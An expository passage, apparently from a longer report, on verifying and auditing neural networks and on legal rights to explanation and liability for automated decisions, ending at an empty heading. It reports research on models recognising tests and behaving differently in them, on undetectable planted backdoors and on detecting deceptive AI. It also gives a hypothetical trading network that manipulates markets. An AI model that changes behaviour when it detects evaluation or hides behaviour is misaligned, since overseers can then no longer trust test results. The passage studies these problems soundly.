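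### Proving a property for every input

A system that warns pilots of a collision needs stronger assurance than good average performance on tests. Formal verification can provide it by proving mathematically that a network meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated range. This requires access to the network's weights, but not an understanding of what any unit is for.

The method depends on the fact that a ReLU unit is always either off, outputting zero, or on, passing its sum through unchanged. Once we fix which units are on, the rest of the network is ordinary addition and multiplication by constants. Network A, which controlled the staircase light, has two such units and therefore four possible combinations. With each slider between 0 and 1, they work out like this:

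| h1 | h2 | When this happens | Brightness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | x1 + x2 is 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | x1 + x2 is above 0 and at most 1 | x1 + x2 |
| On | On | x1 + x2 is above 1 | 2 − (x1 + x2) |
| Off | On | Never | – |

The last combination is impossible because h2 is on only if the sum is above 1, and h1 is off only if the sum is zero or less. In the other three, the brightness is always between 0 and 1, which proves the light can never exceed full brightness.

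A verifier can also find mistakes. Suppose the light must be off whenever the two sliders are level. In the second row, level sliders give a brightness of 2·x1, so the verifier will report a counterexample such as (0.5, 0.5), where the brightness is 1. The engineer's million tests could not have found it, because each had one slider at an end.

Larger networks have too many combinations of active and inactive units to list. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford published a verifier called Reluplex and tried it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and five outputs, which scored possible instructions such as a sharp left turn. Each also had 300 hidden units in six layers, and so 2^300 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable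 universe.

Reluplex searches for an input that would break the requirement. It builds on linear programming, a technique from the 1940s for solving systems of equations and inequalities. It first treats each unit's sum and output as separate numbers, which makes the problem easy but may give a solution that no real network could produce, such as a unit with a sum of −2 and an output of 5. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time. It considers a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately only if the unit keeps needing repair, and it drops any case that proves impossible. If it rules out every case, no input can break the requirement.

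For one 300-unit network, this reduced the search to about a million (2^20) cases, according to Stanford Engineering's *Finally, a peek inside the 'black box' of machine learning systems*. A typical question in the article is whether the system could ever fail to warn about an aircraft approaching from the right. The researchers proved that several requirements of this type held. For another requirement, Reluplex found an input on which a network gave the wrong advice, confirming a fault also seen in simulations.

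Reluplex could not handle networks with millions of units. Newer verifiers calculate a range of possible values for each layer, which is faster than checking cases one by one. Their developers have tried them on image-recognition networks with more than 100 million weights, but the properties they check on networks of that size are usually modest, for example that a tiny change to the pixels in one photograph will not change its label. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may also not hold for the rounded arithmetic that computers perform.

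For chatbots, nobody also knows how to write a requirement such as "never gives dangerous medical advice" as a condition on numbers. Even when engineers can write the requirement precisely, a proof covers only the network, not its surroundings. If a faulty sensor reports that an approaching aircraft is far away, a verified network may advise the pilot to do nothing.

### Checking each answer

Checking a network's answers is sometimes easier than verifying the network itself. If a network outputs 17 × 23 as a factorization of 391, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check it, without knowing how the network produced them. A user who rejects every answer that fails the check will never accept a wrong one, however unreliable the network is.

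Mathematicians can now check an AI-written proof without knowing how the model found it. In the programming language Lean, every step of a proof has to follow from axioms, definitions or earlier steps, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks that it does. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a Lean version, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Earlier that month it had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, also with a Lean version. Nobody could have predicted these proofs line by line, and nobody can fully explain how the models found them, but this casts no doubt on the theorems.

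People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they wanted to prove, since the kernel will also accept a proof of a different statement. This is usually much less work than reading the proof.

The approach also needs a checker that is more trustworthy than the network. Developers often use a second AI model to check the first, but Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt that the two will make different mistakes. Two chatbots trained on similar text may make the same false claim about a medicine. Many tasks also have no quick check, since a doctor, for example, has to wait five years to confirm a five-year prognosis.

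### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a system fails on inputs like those in the test, but an attacker will look for different ones. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in a billion, ordinary users will rarely see them, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until it works and then publish the result. The failure rate measured in the test may be accurate and still be of little use for predicting how often the system will fail once people attack it. Testers therefore play the attacker themselves, but if they find no weakness, they have shown only that the system withstood attackers with their own skill and patience.

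A model that recognises tests causes a similar problem, since it may behave differently in a test than in use. Such recognition is now common. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all traditional evaluations.

Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but recognises 950 of them as tests and behaves well in those whatever it would do otherwise. Only the other 50 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3/50, or 6%. If it recognises all 1,000, the tests provide no bound.

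Researchers have begun to measure whether a model that recognises a test behaves differently in it. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers weakened some of the internal features associated with recognising artificial situations, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. An outsider with access only to the model's replies could not have run this experiment. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, is an alternative that doesn't require looking inside the model.

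In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can train a model with hidden behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will find.

### How much access auditors need

Auditors often get no more access than an ordinary customer. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue that this is too little. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small change to an input would most increase the chance of a failure, which is far more efficient than trying one prompt after another. The auditor can also train a copy of the model further to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that its developer trained it not to display. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, technical documents and results of the developer's own tests,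 because these suggest where to look.

Most of these methods use the inside of a network without interpreting it. For example, a 2017 program called DeepXplore tracks which neurons a set of tests has activated and searches for inputs that activate the rest. *A Whitebox Solution for Blackbox-Like Behaviors*, a commentary on the program, compares this "neuron coverage" to checking which lines of code a software test has run. It also predicts that other researchers will improve on the measure. The staircase example shows why improvement is needed. The four original switch positions activate every hidden unit in both networks, so coverage is complete, but these tests don't distinguish the two networks.

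Companies worry that auditors could leak the weights or other trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work on the company's premises, or run their calculations remotely on its computers without receiving a copy of the model. Both would cost money, but they make secrecy a weak reason to refuse all access.

A better argument for black-box audits is that they have worked. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru submitted photographs of faces to three commercial programs that classified people as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru did not need the companies' permission or the programs' weights, and anyone who doubted the result could repeat the test. If auditors had to wait for deeper access, companies could delay or prevent embarrassing audits by withholding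 it.

It is also unclear how much auditors can learn by examining the inside of a large model. Neel Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to detect deception reliably in very capable models, and that developers should combine the two.

Whether customer access is enough for an audit depends largely on what the audit is meant to establish. A single bad answer proves that a system can fail, so a critic who wants to expose a fault may need only an ordinary customer account. A company that wants to show that a fault is rare must run many trials that resemble real use, which outsiders usually can't do. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, for example, required a large collection of users' conversations, which an ordinary auditor doesn't have. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case for faults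 that an attacker might exploit or a model might hide during a test, because auditors with only customer access must use the slowest way of searching and can't check whether the model recognised the test.

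## Legal rights to reasons for an automated decision

People who have lost a loan, a job or their liberty after an automated system assessed them usually want to know whether it made a mistake in their case, which its overall error rate can't show. Over the past decade, courts and legislators in the United States and Europe have been working out what officials and companies must tell these people, and "black box" has become a common name for the problem. In most of the leading cases, however, the main obstacle to an explanation was secrecy, and as far as the judgments show, none of the cases involved a neural network.

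People who cite these cases in arguments about AI can easily miss this. Rystrøm and colleagues found a similar mismatch in research on government, where 31% of the papers they analysed motivated their work with one kind of system and then studied another.

### Why an accuracy rate is not a reason

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 950 of whom would have failed to repay. The lender can truthfully tell all 1,000 that its refusals are right 95% of the time. This doesn't help the 50 it refused wrongly, because the same statement applies to everyone it refused.

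A specific reason is more useful. Under the lender's formula described earlier, an applicant with two missed payments and three years at the same address scored 76 and needed 80. If the lender says that the missed payments lowered the score by 30 points, the applicant might produce a receipt showing that one payment was on time, which would raise the score to 91. The applicant might also argue that both payments failed because of a fault at the bank, which the formula can't take into account. Either argument could succeed even if the formula is very accurate for everyone else.

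### A risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's risk scores from COMPAS, the program for which Cynthia Rudin's team found a four-line replacement. The scores were high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

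Loomis appealed, arguing that nobody could check whether the scores were accurate because the program's developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret and would not reveal how it weighted each factor. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that using the scores had not violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The report listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's record, including 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have offered other evidence that the scores were too high.

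The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Every report that includes a score must warn that the weights are secret, that nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring and updating. The decision was unanimous. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer had said he didn't design the program for sentencing. In June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

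The court's reasoning deals only with scores that are wrong because the input data are wrong. Loomis could check whether the report counted his arrests correctly, but not how much they added to his score. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the sentencing judge didn't know whether the program was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The warnings caution judges about scores in general, but they don't help anyone find out whether a particular score is mistaken.

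The state's better argument was that the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. If that was true, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history were sufficient reasons for the sentence, and Loomis could contest both. But then the score only gave the decision an appearance of scientific support.

The obstacle in this case was secrecy and not complexity, so publishing the weights would have given Loomis most of what he asked for.

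### Teachers' scores in Houston

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district judged many of its teachers partly by a statistical program called EVAAS. The program compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the Texas average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. For example, if the standard error was 1.5, a teacher whose students fell 3 points short of average progress would score exactly −2 and be in the second-lowest category. A shortfall of 3.02 points would lower the score to −2.01 and put the teacher in the lowest category.

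The district wanted at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective to leave, but only 20% to 25% of them did each year. The software company SAS kept the program's code secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' main claim to go to trial. The court relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but the samples no longer existed, so nobody could retest them. An appeal court had found this unfair. Houston's teachers were in much the same position, because the district gave them a general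 description of EVAAS but not the means to recalculate a score. Even their expert witness, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, couldn't reproduce the scores. Relying on the expert's evidence, the court wrote that without the company's secret information the scores would "remain a mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge".

Even if the formula had been published, a teacher would have needed every teacher's data to check a single score, because the program analysed all the teachers together and a mistake in one teacher's data could change other teachers' scores. The district had also told teachers that it would not correct individual scores, partly because it would have to pay for the whole analysis again.

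The court rejected the teachers' other argument, that EVAAS was so volatile and biased that using it at all was irrational. One of their own experts had accepted that there was good evidence that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results, and the court held that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The program could therefore be accurate enough to use as a policy and still be an unfair basis for dismissing a particular teacher.

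The court saw no need to make SAS reveal its secrets. It wrote that if a public body can't use a secret program fairly, the remedy is to overturn the policy. The district settled before trial. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on these scores, since the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Nitrogen calculations in the Netherlands

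Thirteen days after the Houston opinion, a Dutch court applied the term "black box" to publicly owned software that calculated pollution rather than judging people. Nitrogen from farms, traffic and industry damages heaths and peat bogs, and the Dutch government required officials to use a program called AERIUS to calculate how much a project would deposit on protected land. A project that added no more than 0.05 moles per hectare per year generally needed no permission. If it added between 0.05 and 1 mole, its owner usually only had to notify the authorities. Above 1 mole, the owner needed a permit. A conservation group challenged permits granted under this system.

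The Dutch Council of State is the country's highest court for many disputes with the government. In a 2017 ruling, it was concerned that opponents of a permit could not see the choices, data and assumptions behind the calculation used for the permit, and so could not contest it on equal terms with the authorities (Raad van State, 2017). The court wrote that such a decision could be a "black box" from their point of view. It required the responsible ministers to publish these choices, data and assumptions fully, in good time and without waiting for a request. The lawyer Rachid Benhadi (2019) complained in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* that legal journals had discussed the environmental side of the ruling at length and ignored this part.

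Unlike a neural network, AERIUS calculates deposits using rules that people wrote, but it is still complex. Rystrøm and colleagues note that thousands of interacting rules can be too much for a person to follow, even when people wrote every one. Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government* quotes the complaint that "the Minister herself could not explain the system". Publishing the rules and data was still a useful remedy, because a conservation group can hire someone to check them.

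The Dutch court's remedy was broader than what Loomis or the Houston teachers had sought, which was to check their own scores. The court required the ministers to make the basis of the calculations available to everyone, including people who objected to a neighbour's permit.

### Systems that change their own rules

Two European decisions have dealt directly with machine learning, although neither concerned a particular neural network.

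In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council reviewed a data protection law that allowed public authorities to make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. It upheld the law only because of its safeguards. An authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm was applied in their case. If it can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The Council also concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

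The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar conclusion in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). A Belgian human rights group had challenged EU rules under which the authorities collect data on everyone flying into or out of the EU. Police units compare the data with "pre-determined criteria" to decide whom to examine more closely. The Court upheld the rules but interpreted them narrowly. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the Court reasoned that criteria aren't "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change them, or their weights, without human intervention or review.

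The Court also linked opacity to the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It was concerned that nobody might be able to find out why a program had selected a particular passenger (Verfassungsblog, 2023), which would leave a passenger who suspects discrimination without evidence to show a judge.

These decisions combine the concern that a system may change its criteria while in use with the concern that its results may be hard to explain, and the two call for different remedies. A system that changes its criteria is unpredictable because nobody can say in advance which rule it will apply next month. A trained neural network with fixed weights doesn't change its criteria, and an authority can approve each new version before using it. A ban on self-revising systems therefore doesn't rule out such a network, although a duty to explain its decisions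 might.

The politician Patrick Breyer described the passenger ruling as a ban on "black box machine-learning algorithms" in a press release the same day, *Court ruling on passenger data*. His description is broader than the Court's point about self-learning systems, but the Court's concern about the right to a remedy gives it some support. A fixed network that nobody can explain would leave the passenger with the same difficulty in seeking a remedy.

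### A ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court papers as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to conclude that CK could not afford it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, so CK asked how the agency had reached its result.

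The agency replied that it had given certain social and demographic data about CK equal weight, and sent a score indicating that CK's credit was very good. An Austrian court decided that this reply did not meet the agency's duty, but the city authorities refused to enforce the decision, and the dispute went to a court in Vienna. An expert appointed by that court said that CK needed the data, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that the information could be checked.

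The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. In its questions, the Vienna court used "black box" unusually, to mean an arrangement in which the agency would show protected information only to a court or regulator. This would let a judge check the agency's answer and still protect other people's data.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right exists mainly to let them express their view and contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't meet its duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The company also can't refuse to give an explanation because the calculation is complicated.

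The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. It also said the agency would have to explain any difference between the result it sent CK and the one it sent the phone company.

Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they can't decide for themselves what to withhold. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a secret or another person's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much to disclose. The Court held that an Austrian law conflicted with the GDPR because it generally denied people access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

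Nothing in the judgment suggests that the agency used a neural network, and equal weighting would be a simple calculation. CK's problem was that the agency had kept its method secret and that what it did disclose didn't match the refusal. But the Court's reasoning also covers complex systems, so a company that uses a neural network has the same duty to explain as one that uses a simple formula.

A credit agency can't avoid the duty to give reasons just because a lender made the final decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

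### Newer rights in Europe, and an older one in America

EU law now gives people a right to an explanation in at least three places, as SmarterArticles (2026), in *The Hollow Explanation*, describes.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences |
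| Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, Article 18 | Assessments of creditworthiness that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, contact with a person, and a review of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk AI systems and harm a person's health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

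The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those that are "solely" automated, so a lender whose staff really do review each score can argue that the rules don't apply to it. It can't make that argument under the credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers decisions that "involve" automated processing.

Article 86 covers systems used for purposes such as hiring, assessing creditworthiness and pricing life insurance. Under the AI Act's original timetable, it applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, including the rules that define which systems count as high-risk, to as late as December 2027. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, its practical effect depends on when those rules start.

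In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Its implementing regulation requires those reasons to be specific, such as "two missed payments in the last two years", so a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or give a score of "76 points". The lender must give its actual main reasons, even if they seem to have little to do with repaying a loan. For example, if an applicant's uncharged phone was one of the main reasons, the lender would have to say so.

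In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, published guidance explaining that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when they use complex algorithms. If a model is too opaque for the lender to identify those reasons, the lender can't lawfully use it for that decision. The guidance interpreted existing law, so the duty to give reasons applies whether or not the guidance remains in force.

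The American rule makes lenders responsible for choosing models whose decisions they can explain. This reverses the usual argument that nobody can be held responsible for an opaque model's decisions because they can't be explained.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Lenders that use neural networks often take the reasons they give for a decision from separate software that estimates how much each input contributed. These post hoc explanations are sometimes wrong, as Rudin points out. A wrong explanation seems to fail both the Court of Justice's requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied" and American law's requirement to give the actual reasons.

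The Court suggested telling people what would have changed the result, which avoids this problem. A lender can change one item in an application, run the network again and see whether the answer changes. The lender observes the effect directly instead of estimating it, and doesn't need to understand what happens inside the network. SmarterArticles traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who called it explanation "without opening the black box".

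However, there are usually many such facts, and the lender can choose which to disclose. The applicant who scored 76 would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, two more years at the same address or a fully charged phone. If the record of a missed payment is wrong and the lender mentions only the address, its statement is true but the applicant will not discover the mistake.

Researchers publishing in 2026 also doubted how much technical explanations help. According to SmarterArticles, Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber conducted a systematic review and found that most research meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so. The Polish legal scholar Łukasz Górski called technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and three researchers in Germany argued that the most popular methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

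An accurate explanation can leave a mistake undetected. Suppose a programmer entering the lender's formula typed 50 instead of 15 as the penalty for a missed payment. An applicant who had missed two payments would be correctly told that they lowered the score by 100 points, but couldn't tell from the explanation that the 50 was a typing error. To find that out, the applicant would need something to compare it with, such as the lender's written policy or the scores of similar applicants. The Vienna court's expert wanted a list of other scores for much the same reason.

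Defenders of automated decisions reply that human reasons can be false too, as Zerilli and colleagues argued about judges. But a stated reason can protect people even if it isn't the real cause of a decision. Suppose a school says it dismissed a teacher for being late five times, when the real reason was that the head teacher disliked them. If the attendance record shows the teacher was late only once, a tribunal can overturn the dismissal without finding out what the head teacher was thinking.

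Reasons for a software decision can work in the same way, and they are easier to test than a judge's reasons because a model, unlike a judge's deliberations, can be run again with one fact changed. If a lender blames a missed payment, and the applicant proves that the payment was on time, the lender can correct the record and rerun the model. If the model still rejects the application, the missed payment was not the whole explanation.

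This protection works only if the person who hears the complaint can change the result and is willing to do so. Houston's school district argued that its scores were only one factor that a hearing officer might or might not consider. The court replied that "it beggars belief" that any hearing officer could freely disregard the scores, given the district's stated goal of removing teachers who scored low.

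## Foreseeability, fault and proof when an opaque system causes harm

Someone injured by an automated system needs compensation, which a right to reasons does not provide. Getting it usually requires finding somebody with a legal duty to pay. According to the last part of the argument from opacity, nobody can fairly have that duty if nobody can interpret or predict the system.

The argument sounds strongest where the law requires fault. An injured person typically has to prove that someone intended the harm or was careless, and that this caused the injury. Courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm.

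### Bathaee's case that the legal tests fail

The lawyer Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that these tests often stop working when the defendant used a neural network. In premises, the argument runs:

1. Courts work out what people intended or could have foreseen from evidence of human conduct, such as emails, testimony and the instructions in a program.
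2. Nobody writes instructions telling a trained network how to reach its goal, and it may reach the goal in a way that its developers did not foresee.
3. If the developers could not foresee an effect, they did not intend it, and no reasonable person in their position could have foreseen it either.
4. Laws that require intent or foreseeability will therefore rarely apply to harm from such a system.

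Bathaee imagines a developer who trains a network to make money on the stock market and gives it access to prices, news and a Twitter account. The network learns to place orders and quickly withdraw some of them. It also learns to repost news articles, some of them false, before and after it trades. A share price crashes, the network makes a profit, and investors sue the developer for market manipulation, which requires intent. The developer replies that its only instruction to the network was to make a profit.

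Older trading programs left better evidence of intent. In *United States v. Coscia*, a criminal case about a trader who placed orders intending to cancel them, the programmer testified that the trader had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy". No programmer could give such testimony about a strategy that a network had learned from data.

Bathaee finds similar difficulties throughout the law.

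| What the court asks | Example | The difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the defendant mean to bring about this result? | A trading model manipulates prices | The developer asked only for profit |
| What was the defendant's basis for acting or for stating an opinion? | A bank publishes a model's house valuations, which are wrong | The bank sincerely believed the valuations and can't say what they were based on |
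| Is there enough evidence of intent for the case to go ahead? | A judge follows a model that recommends harsher sentences for one race | The judge did not intend to discriminate |
| Could a reasonable person have foreseen the harm? | A model's trades crash a market | Even its developer did not foresee this |
| Did the defendant's false statement influence the victim? | An investment fund's model buys shares in a company that lied | The fund can't show that the lie affected the model's choice |

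How serious the difficulty is depends on what investigators can find out afterwards. Bathaee calls a system a strong black box if they can't learn which inputs mattered, even by experimenting, and a weak one if they can vary the inputs and rank them roughly by importance. He presents both as idealisations. In practice, investigators with a working copy of a network can always change an input and see whether the output changes. A network is likely to resemble a strong black box only if its owner has deleted the version that caused the harm or won't hand it over. The law can require companies to keep and disclose evidence.

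Bathaee also defines the "Black Box Problem" as the inability both to fully understand a system and to predict its outputs. Defining the problem this way assumes that a system that can't be fully understood also can't be predicted, which is the second premise of the argument from opacity.

Bathaee's own conclusion is that the law should change, and not that nobody should be liable. The proposed rules form a sliding scale.

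| | People can see how the model works | The model is a black box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A person supervises the model's decisions** | Courts apply the usual tests | Courts ask whether the person was justified in relying on a model they did not understand |
| **The model acts on its own** | Courts ask whether its developer or user took reasonable care in testing, limiting and monitoring it | The developer or user bears the risk that comes from not understanding it |

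If a black box acting on its own caused harm, a court would ask whether the harm was a foreseeable consequence of deploying such a system, not whether anyone could have predicted the particular decision. Opacity would therefore increase a company's liability, contrary to the argument that opacity reduces it.

### Kroll's reply

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Joshua Kroll rejects Bathaee's third premise. He writes that calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". A company that deploys a system has decided that it is good enough for the job. The company must have had grounds for that decision, and others can ask what they were. Kroll calls the result malpractice if the grounds were inadequate. Doctors can't foresee how every treatment will turn out either, but the law holds them to a standard of care.

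Kroll adds that what people can foresee depends on what they know. The spread of fake news on social media, for example, might have been much more obvious in advance to journalism scholars than to programmers. A company that consults only its own engineers may miss risks that an outsider could have pointed out.

In the trading example, Kroll's approach would lead a court to ask why the developer gave the network a Twitter account, whether anyone first tested it in a simulated market, and whether anyone limited how many orders it could withdraw. The court can answer these questions without interpreting the network. Bathaee also asks whether letting it tweet was reasonable, so the two largely agree about carelessness.

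They differ more on intent, where Bathaee has a better case. A developer who did not know that a network was manipulating prices did not intend the manipulation, however careless the testing was. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, share the concern that laws based on intention might give people who use AI a kind of immunity. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that legal intent has never simply meant what is in someone's mind, because courts routinely infer it or attribute it to companies. Bathaee's own analysis allows for some of this, since a trader who notices a model constantly cancelling orders and chooses not to investigate may be guilty of "willful blindness". But before any warning signs appear, a fraud conviction would usually be unfair. The investors could still have a fair claim to compensation, which needn't depend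 on anyone's guilt.

Kroll goes too far in claiming that designers consider the behaviour of everything they make. Experienced researchers were very surprised when training a model on insecure code changed the attitude it expressed towards humanity, and a developer could have discovered the same thing by accident. This example is still consistent with Kroll's more cautious claim that people can review and constrain effects they can't foresee in detail.

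### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Suppose a developer trains a network on chest X-rays from two hospitals and sells it to a third, which has a different scanner. The network marks a patient's X-ray as clear, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient's lung cancer goes untreated for six months.

The developer of a network that misses a cancer on an X-ray could have foreseen this kind of harm, even though nobody could have predicted before the sale that the network would misread that particular X-ray. Zech and colleagues had shown by 2018 that a network for reading X-rays can become less accurate at an unfamiliar hospital, and a layperson can see that missing a cancer may delay treatment.

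In negligence law, usually only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. In the Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy took one of the lamps, it fell into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but held that the boy could claim compensation because burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

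Judges still have to decide how broadly to describe the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a bath of extremely hot liquid. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man nearby. A splash was foreseeable, but the eruption came from a chemical reaction that nobody at the factory knew about. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as different from a splash, and the man lost. If the court had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid", he might have won.

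The X-ray developer could similarly argue that the patient suffered from an unknown type of error and not just "a missed cancer". Opacity makes this argument harder to win, because a developer that can't explain the error can't easily show that it was a new type. The factory's owners, by contrast, could point to a particular reaction that experiments had identified after the accident.

Every diagnostic test misses some disease, so being able to foresee a miss doesn't by itself make anyone negligent. If the developer tested the network on the hospital's scanner, reported its error rate honestly and monitored its performance, the patient may have no negligence claim against the developer. Selbst (2020) points out in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that most AI tools assist people's decisions rather than replace them, so how people use them matters a great deal. The doctor may have been careless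 in relying on the network, but may also have taken proper care.

The legal scholar Huberman warns that because machines learn, it may be impossible to trace some of the harm they cause to a wrongful act by a designer, manufacturer or user. This is the best argument that no one can fairly be held responsible for an opaque system. But a patient who suffers a rare side effect from a well-tested drug can also be unable to trace the harm to a wrongful act, even if chemists know exactly how the drug works. This problem comes from requiring fault, whether or not people understand the system.

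### Dogs and employees

Courts dealt with harm caused by animals, whose minds nobody could read, long before they dealt with neural networks. Under a traditional rule that many American states still apply, a dog's owner is liable for a bite if they knew or should have known that the dog was dangerous. The victim doesn't have to explain why the dog bit. The keeper of a tiger is generally liable however careful they were, because everyone knows that tigers are dangerous.

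*The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI: whether each person behaved responsibly given what they knew about the system's tendencies. A report that the X-ray network had missed cancers at another hospital could serve as the first bite. The comparison is weaker when a developer updates its model, because the new version may have different faults.

Employers are also liable for people whose behaviour they can't fully predict. Bathaee quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone on a tavern server who sells a customer bad wine. The tavern's owner is liable, even if he never told the server to sell that wine to that customer, because employing someone to serve wine amounts to a "general command" to serve it.

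However, this rule makes employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit, and a network can't commit a wrong because it has no legal duties. An employer's duty to take reasonable care in hiring, training and supervising staff is a closer match. Developers and users of a network can likewise take care in choosing, testing and monitoring it.

### Liability without fault

Strict liability makes someone pay even if nobody was careless, which closes the gap that Huberman describes. Bathaee opposes strict liability as a general rule for AI, arguing that developers can't take precautions or buy suitable insurance against harm they can't predict, and that only large companies could afford the risk.

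Insurers, however, need to predict how often losses will occur and how large they will be, not which X-ray the network will misread. Suppose each harmful misreading costs £50,000 in compensation. If the developer has 1,000 realistic test readings with no harmful mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, so a cautious insurer might allow for losses of up to £150 per X-ray. After 30,000 readings without a harmful mistake, the figure falls to £5. Strict liability would therefore give the developer a financial reason to test the network more, even if nobody learned to interpret it.

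Bathaee's objection is stronger if failures happen together. If 500 hospitals use the same network and a scanner update causes errors at all of them on the same day, an insurer can't rely on most of its customers having a normal year for claims. Insurance might then be too expensive for a start-up, but that would also be a reason to question whether the start-up should sell the network to so many hospitals.

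### The EU's Product Liability Directive

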